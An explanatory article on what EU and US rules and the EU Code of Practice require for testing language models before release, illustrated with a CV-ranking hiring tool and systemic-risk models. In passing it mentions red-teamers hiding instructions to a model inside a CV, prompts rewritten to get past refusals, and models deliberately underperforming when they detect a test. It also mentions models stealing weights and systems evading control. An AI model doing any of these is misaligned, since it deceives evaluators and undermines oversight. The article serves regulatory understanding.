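# Testing language models before release: what US and EU rules and technical standards require

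## Testing before release: terms and sources of obligation

Pre-release testing examines what an AI model can do, and how it fails, before customers or the public can use it. Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, began this testing largely voluntarily. Since 2023, US and EU legislators and agencies have made parts of it legally required and left other parts to contracts and voluntary agreements. Which rules apply depends a good deal on what people will use the model for.

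A software company might build a language model into a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer might rely on the ranking. Anyone with an account might also be able to ask the same model questions about biology. The hiring tool could rank qualified people too low, perhaps more often in one group than another, even when everyone uses it as intended. The biology answers may be accurate, but a few of the people asking may want to make a weapon. Better answers therefore reduce the risk of bad hiring decisions but can increase the risk that someone uses the model to cause harm.

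EU law regulates the hiring tool and the model underneath it separately. Under the AI Act, the hiring tool is a high-risk AI system, one whose use the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or rights. The model, if it is among the most capable, is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, a category the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. The two sets of rules also apply from different dates. After an amendment in 2026, the rules for hiring tools apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a note from the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the amendment did not change the duties on general-purpose models. California's law on the largest models covers only the second kind of risk, not the risk of ranking applicants badly. *Frontier AI safety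 regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists what the law makes large developers manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes by AI systems, and systems that evade control.

### Models, systems and the people responsible

The model is the trained network, and the system is the product built around it, including its instructions, tools and interface. According to a recital of the AI Act (copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. In the hiring case, the system is the ranking software with its upload page and scoring instructions.

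The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a party that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. In the hiring case, the laboratory that trained the model is its provider, the software company is the provider of the ranking tool, and the employer is the deployer. The laboratory may have no contact with applicants, and the employer cannot inspect the network.

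This matters for testing because a system has what the Act calls an intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions and sales material. Testers of a tool meant to rank job applicants can therefore check whether it ranks them well, but they still have to choose how to measure that. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, gives hiring as an example. One employer may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about screening out weak ones, so they need different measures of success.

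A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against, so its testers start from a possible harm and work out how the model could lead to it. Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which sets out detailed steps for complying with the AI Act, write scenarios of how a serious harm might come about. Their tests must then account for the skills of the people who would misuse the model in those scenarios.

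### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well protections restrain it. One example is giving a model 500 biology questions and scoring the answers.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. If a model refuses a question but answers it correctly once the tester rewrites the prompt and adds a search tool, the first result measured the model's tendency to refuse more than its knowledge. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns against tuning elicitation methods so closely to one test that the score means little. Signatories of the EU Code must at least match the elicitation skills of the relevant misusers and must guard against a model deliberately underperforming because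 it detects the test.

Safeguards are measures that prevent misuse of a capable model, such as a filter that blocks a dangerous answer before it reaches the user. The Code's term is "safety mitigations", and its examples include refusals, monitoring and restricting access to vetted users.

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other resources available, usually an internet search. Suppose 10 of 50 novices complete a task with a search engine alone, and 20 of another 50 complete it with a search engine and the model. The developer can report the uplift as 20 percentage points or as a doubling, and the figure it emphasizes can change how alarming the result looks.

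A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards or stops a release. For example, a developer might commit to withhold any model that gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon until stronger filters are in place. The training compute figures in many of these laws, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations, instead determine which models a rule covers. A model can exceed them without having dangerous capabilities.

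Assurance means grounds for others to trust a developer's safety claims. A report by an outside laboratory that ran its own tests provides more assurance than the developer's word, though how much depends on who wrote it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* counts evaluators as independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and the developer does not control their conclusions.

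### Four kinds of test

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions that testers put to every model in the same way. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, likens it to an exam in class and mentions two benchmarks, GPQA and WMDP, that evaluators use for chemistry and biology. Benchmarks are good for screening because they cost little to run and allow comparison between models. They become less useful over time because questions leak into training data, and because a test no longer separates the leading models once they all score near the top. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes how evaluators who want automatic grading drift from what they set out to measure towards whatever a machine can grade.

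For misuse, a low score is probably more informative than a high one. If testers have tried hard to elicit the relevant knowledge and the model still lacks it, the model can hardly provide that knowledge to anyone. A high score doesn't show whether a person could do anything with the model's answers.

The 2023 US executive order on AI, printed in the Federal Register (2023), defines red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, most often by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. In expert red-teaming, biologists might spend days trying to get dangerous help from a model, or a team working on the hiring tool might hide instructions to the model inside a CV. One success proves that a failure can happen, but not how often it will, and a team that finds nothing may have lacked time or skill. That is one reason the Code has rules about both. Evaluators should have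 qualifications such as a relevant doctorate or three years' experience in the field, and the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

Only a controlled trial with people measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Random assignment lets them attribute a difference to the model rather than to, say, more motivated participants choosing the AI group. These trials are slow, expensive and small, and a small trial can miss a real effect. For ethical and safety reasons, participants can't attempt the task that regulators care about most, so they do something harmless that resembles part of it. How far the result applies to a determined attacker with months to spend is a matter of judgement. The developer may also have moved on to a stronger model by the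 time the results are out.

A test of safeguards assumes that the model may have the dangerous ability and checks whether the protections hold. The International Network groups this with red-teaming, and the same people often do both, but a safeguard test has the narrower aim of measuring how much effort it takes to get past a filter or train the refusals out of a model. Under the Code, developers must consider whether safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to weaken later. A good result is weak evidence that safeguards will hold once someone publishes a new way around them. It is even weaker evidence for a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove the refusals and run the model without the developer's filters.

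A developer therefore needs results from two versions of the same model. Capability tests belong on the version with the fewest safeguards, and safeguard tests on the version that customers will use. Under the Code, evaluators get access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. If a benchmark is run only on the customer version, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the capability or that its safeguards blocked the answers.

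### Where the obligation comes from

Statutes have the most force. The AI Act is directly binding law in every EU country, and California's law on frontier models (general models whose training took more than 10^26 operations) carries civil penalties. The California law also requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk, and makes that framework enforceable. Kodama and Chen explain that a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

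A code of practice is less binding than legislation. Signing the EU Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance with the Act by other appropriate methods. But a company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, and the Commission tells such companies in its guidelines to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

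Most technical standards are advice. A company can ignore a testing guide from NIST, the US standards agency, without breaking the law. But once the EU cites a European harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, which is stronger protection than signing a code.

Purchasing and funding conditions bind only those who want the contract or grant. For example, the 2023 executive order directed agencies that fund life-science research to require grant holders to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow a screening framework. A laboratory that refused would have committed no offence, but it would have lost its eligibility for the grant. For a company that sells mainly to government, such a condition can matter more than a statute with small fines.

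The last category is voluntary agreements, which include the testing agreements between leading developers and CAISI, a centre within NIST, and the federal review of new models that President Trump set up in June 2026. The order expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Both the developer and the government can learn a lot from such a review, but the order gives officials no power to hold up the release if the developer withdraws.

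### Must test, must disclose, must pass

A rule may require a developer to test its model, to disclose its tests or to pass them, though people often describe all of these rules as "requiring safety testing". Suppose a developer's own trial shows that its model gives novices real help with a dangerous biological task. If the law requires only testing, the developer has already complied. If the law requires disclosure, the developer must report the result but may then release the model. Only a duty to pass obliges it to hold the model back or fix the problem first.

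The AI Act itself requires developers to test the most capable models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from a Washington think tank, lists model evaluation among the Act's four special obligations for these developers and describes the wording as broad, with no detail on how to comply. The EU Code adds a duty to pass. Its signatories may go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable; otherwise they must restrict or withhold it, add safeguards and assess it again. Signatories set the standard for passing themselves, but according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the risk levels they define must be measurable, include at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. Before release, the developer must justify its decision in a report to the AI Office,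 the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For the hiring tool, the Act sets the requirements, and the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the tool meets them.

A company that must disclose any tests it runs, but need not run any, has a reason not to test. A company whose model must pass tests has a reason to test less rigorously, so the Code's requirements on elicitation and outside evaluators matter as much as its rule on acceptable risk. Disclosure alone can still work if a regulator, customer or court reads the results and can act on them.

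### The 2023 executive order

The United States had a federal disclosure duty for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to direct the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Pending a more precise definition, the duty covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report the results of their red-team tests, including any on whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain, and describe their safety measures. The Federal Register text set no score that a model had to reach. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report only the results of tests they had chosen to run. President Trump revoked the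 order on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). When he signed the voluntary review order in 2026, CIO Dive, a trade publication, recalled that his administration had considered the earlier duty overly burdensome and bad for innovation. CSIS finds that the revoked order's compute threshold is still the reference point for most state bills on frontier models.

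## A hiring tool under the EU's high-risk rules

Unlike the 2023 order, the EU's high-risk rules require a provider to test its system against limits it has set beforehand, and to declare that the system complies before selling it. Suppose the software company in the hiring example is a small firm that pays for access to another company's language model. Its ranking tool extracts work history and skills from each CV, compares them with the job description, scores every applicant and gives a recruiter a shortlist. The firm writes the prompts and scoring rules but doesn't train any models. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined nearly the same arrangement with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They chose it as the hardest case for a provider that has to prove compliance, because much of the evidence is inside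 a model that another company owns.

### Whether the tool is high-risk

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Point 4(a) of that list covers recruitment, including tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

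The firm can't easily avoid the high-risk list by changing how it describes the product. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for comment in May, a product's intended purpose depends on its instructions, contracts and sales material taken together. If they present the product as suitable for almost any use and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. A line in the terms of service ruling out recruitment won't help a firm whose sales demonstration ranks CVs. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes them as the best indication so far of how regulators will approach classification.

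Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list that do only minor work, such as performing a narrow procedural task or polishing work a person has already finished. McCann FitzGerald cites several examples from the draft: software that puts CVs into a searchable database without scoring them, an interview scheduler, and an audit of past hiring decisions that uses anonymised data and isn't used to make current ones. The ranking tool can't use the exemption because it profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them. Letting a recruiter make the final decision doesn't change this. In one of the European Commission's draft examples, recruiters may override a tool's scores, but the tool is still high-risk because the scores are a main input to their decision.

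The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database, although the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, reduced the information it must enter there. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, recommended in 2025 that authorities apply the exemption narrowly and monitor how companies use it. For hiring tools, the Act already narrows it considerably, because systems that profile people can't use it. A firm that wants to avoid the rules still has a reason to describe scoring as sorting, and nobody outside the firm has to check that description before the product goes on sale.

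### When another company owns the model

As the provider of the ranking tool, the firm must show that the whole tool complies, including the parts it can't inspect. The company that trained the model isn't responsible for the ranking.

An employer can also become a provider. If its staff instruct a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, the employer may have changed the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, and Article 25 then puts the provider's duties on the employer. Under the amended text, the chatbot's original provider must help by supplying documentation, known limitations and technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many providers will presumably specify this, which would leave the employer with a provider's duties and little of the information needed to meet them.

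The firm in the example bought a model instead of a finished system, and under the Act it receives only fairly general documentation about the model. Only the AI Office and national authorities receive a fuller file, which includes the training method and the reasons for design choices. Punzi and colleagues find that the EU Code of Practice does little to close this gap, because its documentation form largely keeps the same division.

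The firm has to get the rest by contract. Article 25(4) requires the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the firm needs to comply. The AI Office can recommend standard terms for such contracts, but Punzi and colleagues note that it hasn't published any. The 2026 amendment added this duty to those that carry fines, which a small firm can cite when a large supplier refuses. But the article doesn't list the minimum a model supplier must hand over, and suppliers can plead trade secrets, so much will still depend on the two sides' bargaining power.

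Even with a closed model, the firm can submit CVs that differ only in the name or the applicant's first language, or delete one item at a time, and record how the score changes. An open model also lets it use methods that trace a score back to features of the input, though Punzi and colleagues point out that even open models remain hard to interpret. The CV experiments are good at catching unequal treatment, but they are a weaker basis for telling a rejected applicant why the tool ranked her 40th. Article 86 gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

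### Tests, data and documents

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the July changes in the text of the Act, shows that the central duty to test, in Article 9, is unchanged. Throughout the product's life, the firm must repeatedly identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before selling the tool, it must also test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", such as a limit on the error rate, that it has already defined and that suit the tool's purpose. Defining the limit first prevents the firm from setting one to fit a bad result.

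The firm can run old applications through the tool. Article 60 also lets the firm test it on real applicants before launch, together with a willing employer and under a testing plan.

Article 10 sets quality criteria for data. If a developer doesn't train a model, only its test data have to meet them, and this probably applies to a firm that only prompts a bought-in model. The test CVs need to resemble those the tool will process, including in language and layout. Deciding what counts as a correct ranking is harder. If the firm treats an employer's past decisions as correct, a tool that repeats the employer's old prejudices will score well. If it pays people to label the CVs, the result depends on who they are, so Punzi and colleagues want firms to record how they chose their annotators and whether the group held a variety of views.

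To check for bias between ethnic groups, the firm has to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such sensitive data. An existing permission, which the amendment moved into a new Article 4a, lets a provider process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and where synthetic or anonymised data won't do. The provider must limit access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The amendment extends the permission to employers that use high-risk tools, but doesn't oblige them to check for bias.

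Under Article 15, the tool must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the firm must state the accuracy levels in the tool's instructions. Robustness is hard to ensure when an outside supplier hosts the model, because the supplier may update it and the same CV may then get a different score, although the firm has changed nothing. Punzi and colleagues suggest version control, a fallback for outages and monitoring for unusual outputs. These measures help the firm notice a change, but they can't prevent the supplier from retiring the version the firm tested.

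All of this goes into the technical documentation that Article 11 requires before sale. The file must show that the system complies, and under Annex IV it must include the metrics, the characteristics of the test data and signed, dated test reports. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a year of reviewing language models for release at the bank BNP Paribas. Staff wrote the release documents after the tests, so a document could lose its connection to the results it described if somebody reran the tests. In one review, a manager asked which tests lay behind a score of 0.50, and a colleague had to search a 209-line log to find out. The bank addressed the problem with a dashboard that links each document to the run that produced it.

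Punzi and colleagues needed a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions to cover Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV for recruitment alone. They have not yet tested it with users in real companies. The questions help a firm find what it has overlooked, but after answering them all, it still has to choose its own pass mark.

### Whether a ratio of 0.70 passes

Suppose the firm tests the tool on 500 applicants from each of two groups. The tool shortlists 150 from the first group (30%) and 105 from the second (21%). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.70, below the minimum of 0.80 that the firm wrote down before the test.

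Another 1,000 applicants would give a somewhat different ratio, so the firm also calculates a 95% interval. The usual method takes the logarithm of the ratio, which here has a standard error of the square root of (1/150 − 1/500 + 1/105 − 1/500), or about 0.11. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives an interval of about 0.56 to 0.87. The whole interval is below 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups. But the interval includes 0.80, and if the true ratio were exactly 0.80, a test of this size would still produce 0.70 or less about one time in nine.

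Whether the tool passes depends on a rule the firm may not have thought to write down. The table is based on the assumption that the tool still shortlists 150 from the first group.

| Rule for passing | Fewest from the second group that would pass | Result with 105 |
|---|---|---|
| The interval reaches 0.80 | 96 | Pass |
| The measured ratio is at least 0.80 | 120 | Fail |
| The whole interval is at or above 0.80 | 146 | Fail |

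The most lenient rule is seriously flawed because tools pass more easily when the test is small. With 100 applicants in each group and the same shortlisting rates, the interval would run from 0.43 to 1.14 and the tool would pass comfortably. With 2,000 in each group, the interval would be 0.63 to 0.78 and the tool would fail under every rule in the table. The strictest rule has the opposite problem. With 500 applicants per group, it fails a tool that shortlists 150 from one group and 145 from the other, a difference few people would call discrimination.

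If the firm wrote only "at least 0.80", the natural reading is that 0.70 fails. The documentation has to demonstrate compliance, so it seems right that doubt should count against the firm, but this is an inference from the Act's purpose and no article settles it. The Act doesn't contain the figure 0.80, which resembles a rule of thumb from US employment law, and it doesn't require a ratio, a 95% interval or a particular sample size. Article 9 requires only that the metrics and thresholds be defined before testing and suit the system's purpose. European harmonised standards may eventually supply more detail. Quériaux and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their dashboard, which sorts scores into bands at 0.40 and 0.70. They call those cut-offs policy choices and don't treat the scores as legal conclusions.

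A different metric could reverse the result. Suppose 200 people in the first group and 140 in the second meet the job's requirements, and the tool shortlists only from them. It has then shortlisted 75% of the qualified applicants in each group, so the ratio is 1.0. That would be a good defence if the judgement of who is qualified is sound. If that judgement depends on an unbroken work history, for example, the bias may now lie in the definition of "qualified" instead of the ranking.

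After a failure, the firm should change the tool and test it again on new applicants. It could also lower its minimum to 0.65 for the next version. An inspector who read the signed and dated reports would see this. Even if the tool passes, the firm or the employer could still face a claim under employment or anti-discrimination law, which applies alongside the Act.

### Who checks the result

Before selling the tool, the firm must complete a conformity assessment under Article 43. For a hiring tool, the firm does this itself, without an outside assessor. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation, and checks that it developed the tool as the documents describe. Then it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database.

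Of the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, only the biometric ones can require an outside assessor, which EU law calls a notified body. The biometric uses are remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Even providers of these systems may assess themselves if they have fully applied harmonised standards. According to the Act's recitals, legislators limited outside assessment, at least in the early years, because certifiers' experience was in product safety and the risks here are of a different kind.

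That worry about certifiers is reasonable, but as a result the company that profits from a pass chooses the shortlisting test's metric, minimum and rule for uncertainty, and then grades the result. National market surveillance authorities can later demand the documentation and order the firm to correct the tool or take it off the market. Fines for breaking a provider's duties go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and mid-sized companies. If the company that trained the model sold the hiring tool itself, the AI Office, not the national authority, would supervise the tool.

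The firm must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that it didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance. A supplier's update to the model could well qualify. The firm is safest if its first assessment describes which updates it expects and how it will retest after each one.

### The employer's impact assessment

Before they start using a high-risk system, certain deployers, including some employers, must assess how their use of it could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 requires them to describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, and their arrangements for human oversight and complaints. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers in a few financial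 uses such as credit scoring. A city council that ranks applicants with the tool must therefore do the assessment, but a supermarket chain need not, even if it uses the tool on far more people.

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire as the template for these fundamental rights impact assessments. The AI Office prepared it with input from FRA. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the Commission invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks for deployers willing to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. They may reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires.

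The council depends on the firm here, much as the firm depends on the model supplier. If the instructions include only an overall accuracy figure, the council can't tell that the tool shortlisted one group at 70% of the other's rate. Article 27 sets no limit on that ratio either. The council can add local knowledge, for example that its applicants include many people with foreign qualifications, whom the firm's test data may have left out.

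### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

These duties were originally set to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but an amending act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas reports that the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the original Annex III deadline.

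The European Parliament and Council justify the delay by pointing out that the things companies need to comply were late: the technical standards, the Commission's guidance and the national authorities that were to supervise the rules. They argue that applying the duties anyway would have raised costs and led to different interpretations in different countries. The shortlisting example lends this some support, because without a standard, two careful firms could look at the same 105 shortlisted applicants and reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

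The delay leaves applicants without the protections for another 16 months, although hiring tools are already in use. The duties to consider risks and test for bias don't depend on a finished standard, and a firm can already calculate a ratio to check for bias. The delay also penalises companies that prepared for 2026, and others may conclude that it's better to wait, especially if the standards are late again.

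The strongest reason for concern may be how the rules treat tools already on the market. The high-risk duties don't apply to a system that a provider placed on the market before the new date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the amending regulation, if one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A firm could sell its first copy in November 2027 and keep selling the same tool for years without a conformity assessment. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private employers have no such deadline.

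Tools built on language models may lose this exemption sooner than others. Suppliers replace their models often, and when a supplier retires a model, firms that use it have to switch to another. If regulators treat the switch as a significant change in design, the firm will have to meet the full requirements from then on. The amending regulation doesn't settle whether switching models counts as such a change.

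## The most capable models under the EU Code of Practice

The company that supplies the language model inside a hiring tool has its own duties under the AI Act, which the 2026 amendment didn't postpone. The Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied to new releases since 2 August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for models that were already on the market. Providers must generally document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also test for large-scale harm.

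### How a model enters the category

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if it considers the model equivalent. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the kinds of data a model takes in and produces.

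More models pass a fixed compute threshold every year, although the category is defined by capabilities relative to those of the leading models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the part of the Code that covers these models, opens with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Otherwise, a company well behind the frontier could have to run the same tests as OpenAI.

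Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't specify which tests to run or what results are good enough. Until a European harmonised standard exists, providers can rely on the voluntary Code to demonstrate compliance. Signing the Code is weak evidence of compliance by itself, and the AI Office can still check whether the provider did what it promised.

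### The framework and the list of risks

A signatory first writes a framework describing how it will assess and manage systemic risk. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in the category, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

The framework defines levels of risk, which the Code calls tiers, and describes the protections the provider would need at each one. It also gives the provider's estimate of when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. If governments or other outsiders influence release decisions, the framework must describe how. It also sets points during development, such as a certain amount of training compute, at which the provider runs quicker tests that needn't meet the standards for a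 full evaluation. The provider reviews the framework at least once a year after release, and sooner if a serious incident casts doubt on it. The review must list any occasions when the provider didn't follow the framework.

Next the provider must identify the risks that the particular model poses to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples in the appendix include major accidents and concentration of power. Whatever else it finds, every signatory must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people.

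The Code describes the CBRN risk as the risk of enabling attacks or accidents. This includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the harm they could cause, at any stage from design and acquisition to use. A study of novices alone would miss part of this risk, because a model that gives beginners nothing they couldn't find elsewhere might still save a trained specialist months of work.

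The Code sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", so the provider has to decide what it means. Providers must define tiers based on the model's capabilities for the four listed risks, such as CBRN risk, but may use another criterion for other risks if tiers don't suit them. At least one tier must cover capabilities the current model hasn't reached, so every signatory has to write down what a more dangerous model than its own could do.

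### What counts as an adequate test

The full evaluation before release must be state of the art and reproducible, and must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The Code's examples of methods include question sets, red-teaming, simulations and trials with people, but none of these is compulsory. A provider can therefore assess biological risk without running a trial of whether its model helps novices. The appendix sets more specific requirements for the quality of the testers' work.

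| Subject | What the Code requires | Latitude for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Effort at least equal to that of the relevant misusers, with tools like those the model will have in use | The provider writes the scenarios that determine who the relevant misusers are |
| Testers | Technical skill combined with knowledge of the risk, such as a relevant doctorate, three years in the field, or having designed a recognised evaluation method | The qualifications are only indicative |
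| Access | The version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning and its internal signals | Only "as appropriate", with allowance for security |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests | At least 20 business days is an example that suits most evaluations, not a fixed minimum |
| External evaluators | Qualified and independent people, in addition to the provider's own team | Two exceptions |

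To elicit a model's capabilities under the Code, testers may have to retrain it for the task, give it more computing time per answer or connect it to software tools, in addition to rewriting prompts. The provider must also pay for engineers who check the results for software bugs and unnoticed refusals.

A provider doesn't need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have completed the Code's whole process or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, and there must be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the provider must not foresee any materially different route to harm. The provider also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model,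 including its weights if another company made it. The exception will therefore mostly help companies that release smaller versions of their own models, or models weaker than one whose weights are public, and shouldn't cover a new flagship that beats its predecessor on the relevant benchmarks.

The other exception applies when a provider searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. The provider may then proceed without them but must account for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk. This rule is sensible while the profession is young and has few qualified firms, but it gives a provider that wants to release quickly little reason to help more evaluators qualify. The Code also doesn't specify how much wider the safety margin should be.

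External testing continues after release. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and to the versions of those models with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days.

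### The decision to go ahead

The provider uses the results to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate". The provider then compares the model with its risk tiers, adds the safety margin and decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Signatories may develop a model further, release it or use it themselves only if they find all of these risks acceptable.

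A signatory can redefine a tier that its new model is about to reach. It must record the change and the reasons in a log that goes to the AI Office. This makes the change hard to hide, but the Code doesn't require the Office's consent.

If a favourable decision depends on safeguards, the provider must test them against people trying to break them, including by retraining the model. The safeguards must also suit how the provider distributes the model. Separate rules require the provider to protect the model's weights from theft. It must plan for attackers at least comparable to a group of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, and for insiders, which under the Code include AI models. The required measures include a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a model from reaching other computers. A model less capable than one whose weights are publicly available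 is exempt from these security rules, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### When the AI Office sees the results

The provider must submit the model report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit the report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead and any material changes in the wider risk landscape, but not the full test results. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the complete evidence. Even a provider that meets the original deadline may submit its report on launch day, and the chapter does not require it to wait for the Office's approval before releasing the model.

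The full report must justify the release and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk once safeguards are in place, and include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official reading these samples can notice, for example, that an answer marked as ignorance was really a refusal. The provider must attach any available reports by external evaluators or explain why it had none. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

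Signatories share most of this only with the AI Office. They publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, whereas California's law makes public disclosure a central duty.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could ask for cooperation but couldn't compel it. Since 2 August 2026, it can demand information under Article 91, evaluate a model and obtain access to it under Article 92, and order corrective measures under Article 93 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). Those measures can include taking a model off the market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate models before their release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

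The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described some of the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers keep people or AI from stealing a model, how much access external evaluators get, what developers do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A company that ignores a request can expect another, and then a fine for not answering.

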